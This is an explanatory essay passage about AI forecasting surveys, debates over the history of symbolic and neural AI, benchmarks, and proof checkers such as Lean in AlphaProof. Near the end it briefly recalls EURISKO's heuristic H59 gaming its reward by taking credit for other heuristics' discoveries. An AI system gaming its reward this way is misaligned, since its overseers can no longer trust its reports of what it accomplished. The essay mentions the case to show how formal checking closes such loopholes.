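AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys, published its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers had answered more than a year and a half earlier, in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only 10 percent of those invited replied, and that people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

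| Source | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's forecasters for 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| The blog Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outdoes 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
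| AI Impacts | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

The two AI Impacts figures come from the same survey and describe nearly the same event, yet they are 56 years apart. Earlier versions of the survey had a similar gap, which Grace and colleagues could not explain. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation", or the preceding questions about surgeons and lorry drivers may have made them more cautious. Either way, the wording of the question can affect the forecast more than all the developments in AI between 2016 and 2024.

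The survey's main date has also stopped receding. Respondents put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the expected wait shrank by 27 years in eight years. Most of the forecasters behind Armstrong and Sotala's pattern had predicted it about the same number of years ahead, regardless of when they made their forecasts.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger who gave the 2034 estimate calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his model. He thinks it could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or become extremely fast. The large surveys took place before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

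### Whether the approaches really succeeded one another

In his columns for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes much of the view that each approach to AI replaced the one before and began where it left off. People who describe these approaches as steps toward an intelligence explosion usually take that view for granted.

The approaches overlapped from the start. Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy, and Minsky had done early work on neural networks. Haigh cites another historian, Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that people working on pattern recognition were a largely separate community, often in engineering schools. They kept training machines to classify things while AI laboratories wrote rules, so learning from data was not new to them in the 1980s.

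The quarrel over perceptrons was partly about status. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* notes that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were Minsky, Simon, Newell and McCarthy, who had founded the three leading AI laboratories. By the mid-1970s Rosenblatt was dead, and Simon and Newell had made symbol processing central to the field. By the 1980s AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks. Minsky and Papert's proof was correct but covered only certain machines. Their position in the field helps explain why so many people thought it applied to neural networks in general.

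"Winter" is also too broad a word for what happened to funding. Haigh found growth in membership in the 1970s, and TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him, says AI research was also spreading internationally. Another historian of AI, Nils Nilsson, called the decade from 1975 a boom. Haigh places the real winter after the expert-systems bubble burst and describes it as a two-decade slump. Yet neural networks attracted new interest in the middle of that slump. In 1994 the head of the AI group at Manchester University listed them as the most recent of the field's few successes, apparently not knowing that they were older than the name "artificial intelligence".

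In hindsight, it is easy to tell the history of AI as steady progress towards the method that won. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, for example, presents 70 years of AI as a series of victories for general methods, one of which Sutton had developed. Such histories also leave out approaches that led elsewhere. A 1996 textbook listed artificial life, the study of programs that evolve, as one of three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks, but it soon faded as a field.

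Experts did not recognize the supposed progression from symbolic AI to neural networks while it was happening. In 2012 and 2013, just after AlexNet's victory, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48 percent of respondents. Neural networks got 40 percent, large datasets 36 percent and logic-based systems 21 percent.

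### What shared tests settled

These objections can go too far, because ImageNet was decided by test results, not prestige. Every entrant in 2012 had the same pictures to label, and AlexNet beat programs whose specialised methods people had refined for years. In speech recognition, Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft in 2009 and, within months, matched a system that a large company had worked on for more than a decade. Test results like these brought neural networks back after textbooks had left them out.

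A benchmark shows which method does best on one task with the data and computers of the time. On handwritten digits in the 1990s, for example, neural networks and support vector machines performed almost equally well, and a reasonable judge could have backed either. Later results showed that learned features work better than hand-made ones for recognising images and speech, but they do not rule out further uses for symbolic methods.

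### Symbolic methods return as proof checkers

Mathematics is now the clearest case of symbolic AI and machine learning working together. A proof checker such as Lean is a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every line follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked. A language model asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and then claim that their sum is 2mn. The checker rejects that line, the model tries 2(m + n) instead, and the checker accepts it.

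Dividing the work between a language model and a checker eases the combinatorial explosion that limited programs such as the Logic Theorist. The model's learned guesses about which step to try replace hand-written heuristics. These guesses are often wrong, but they do no harm because the checker catches every faulty step.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined a language model, the proof checker Lean and AlphaZero's learning method. Lean's checks provided the reward, so the system could train on millions of problems without a person marking its work. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in all.

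A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported solving five of the six new problems with models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, without a checker. Symbolic checking is therefore not essential for problems of that kind, but it matters more when a machine produces proofs that are too long or too numerous for mathematicians to read.

Such a checker also closes the loophole that let EURISKO's heuristic H59 get credit for other heuristics' discoveries, since a false proof can't earn a reward. But it guarantees only that the proof fits the formal statement. If the translation into Lean changes the meaning of the problem, the system may prove the wrong thing, and someone who understands the mathematics has to catch the error. Most claims in AI research are about how a trained model behaves, and Lean can't replace the experiments that test them.
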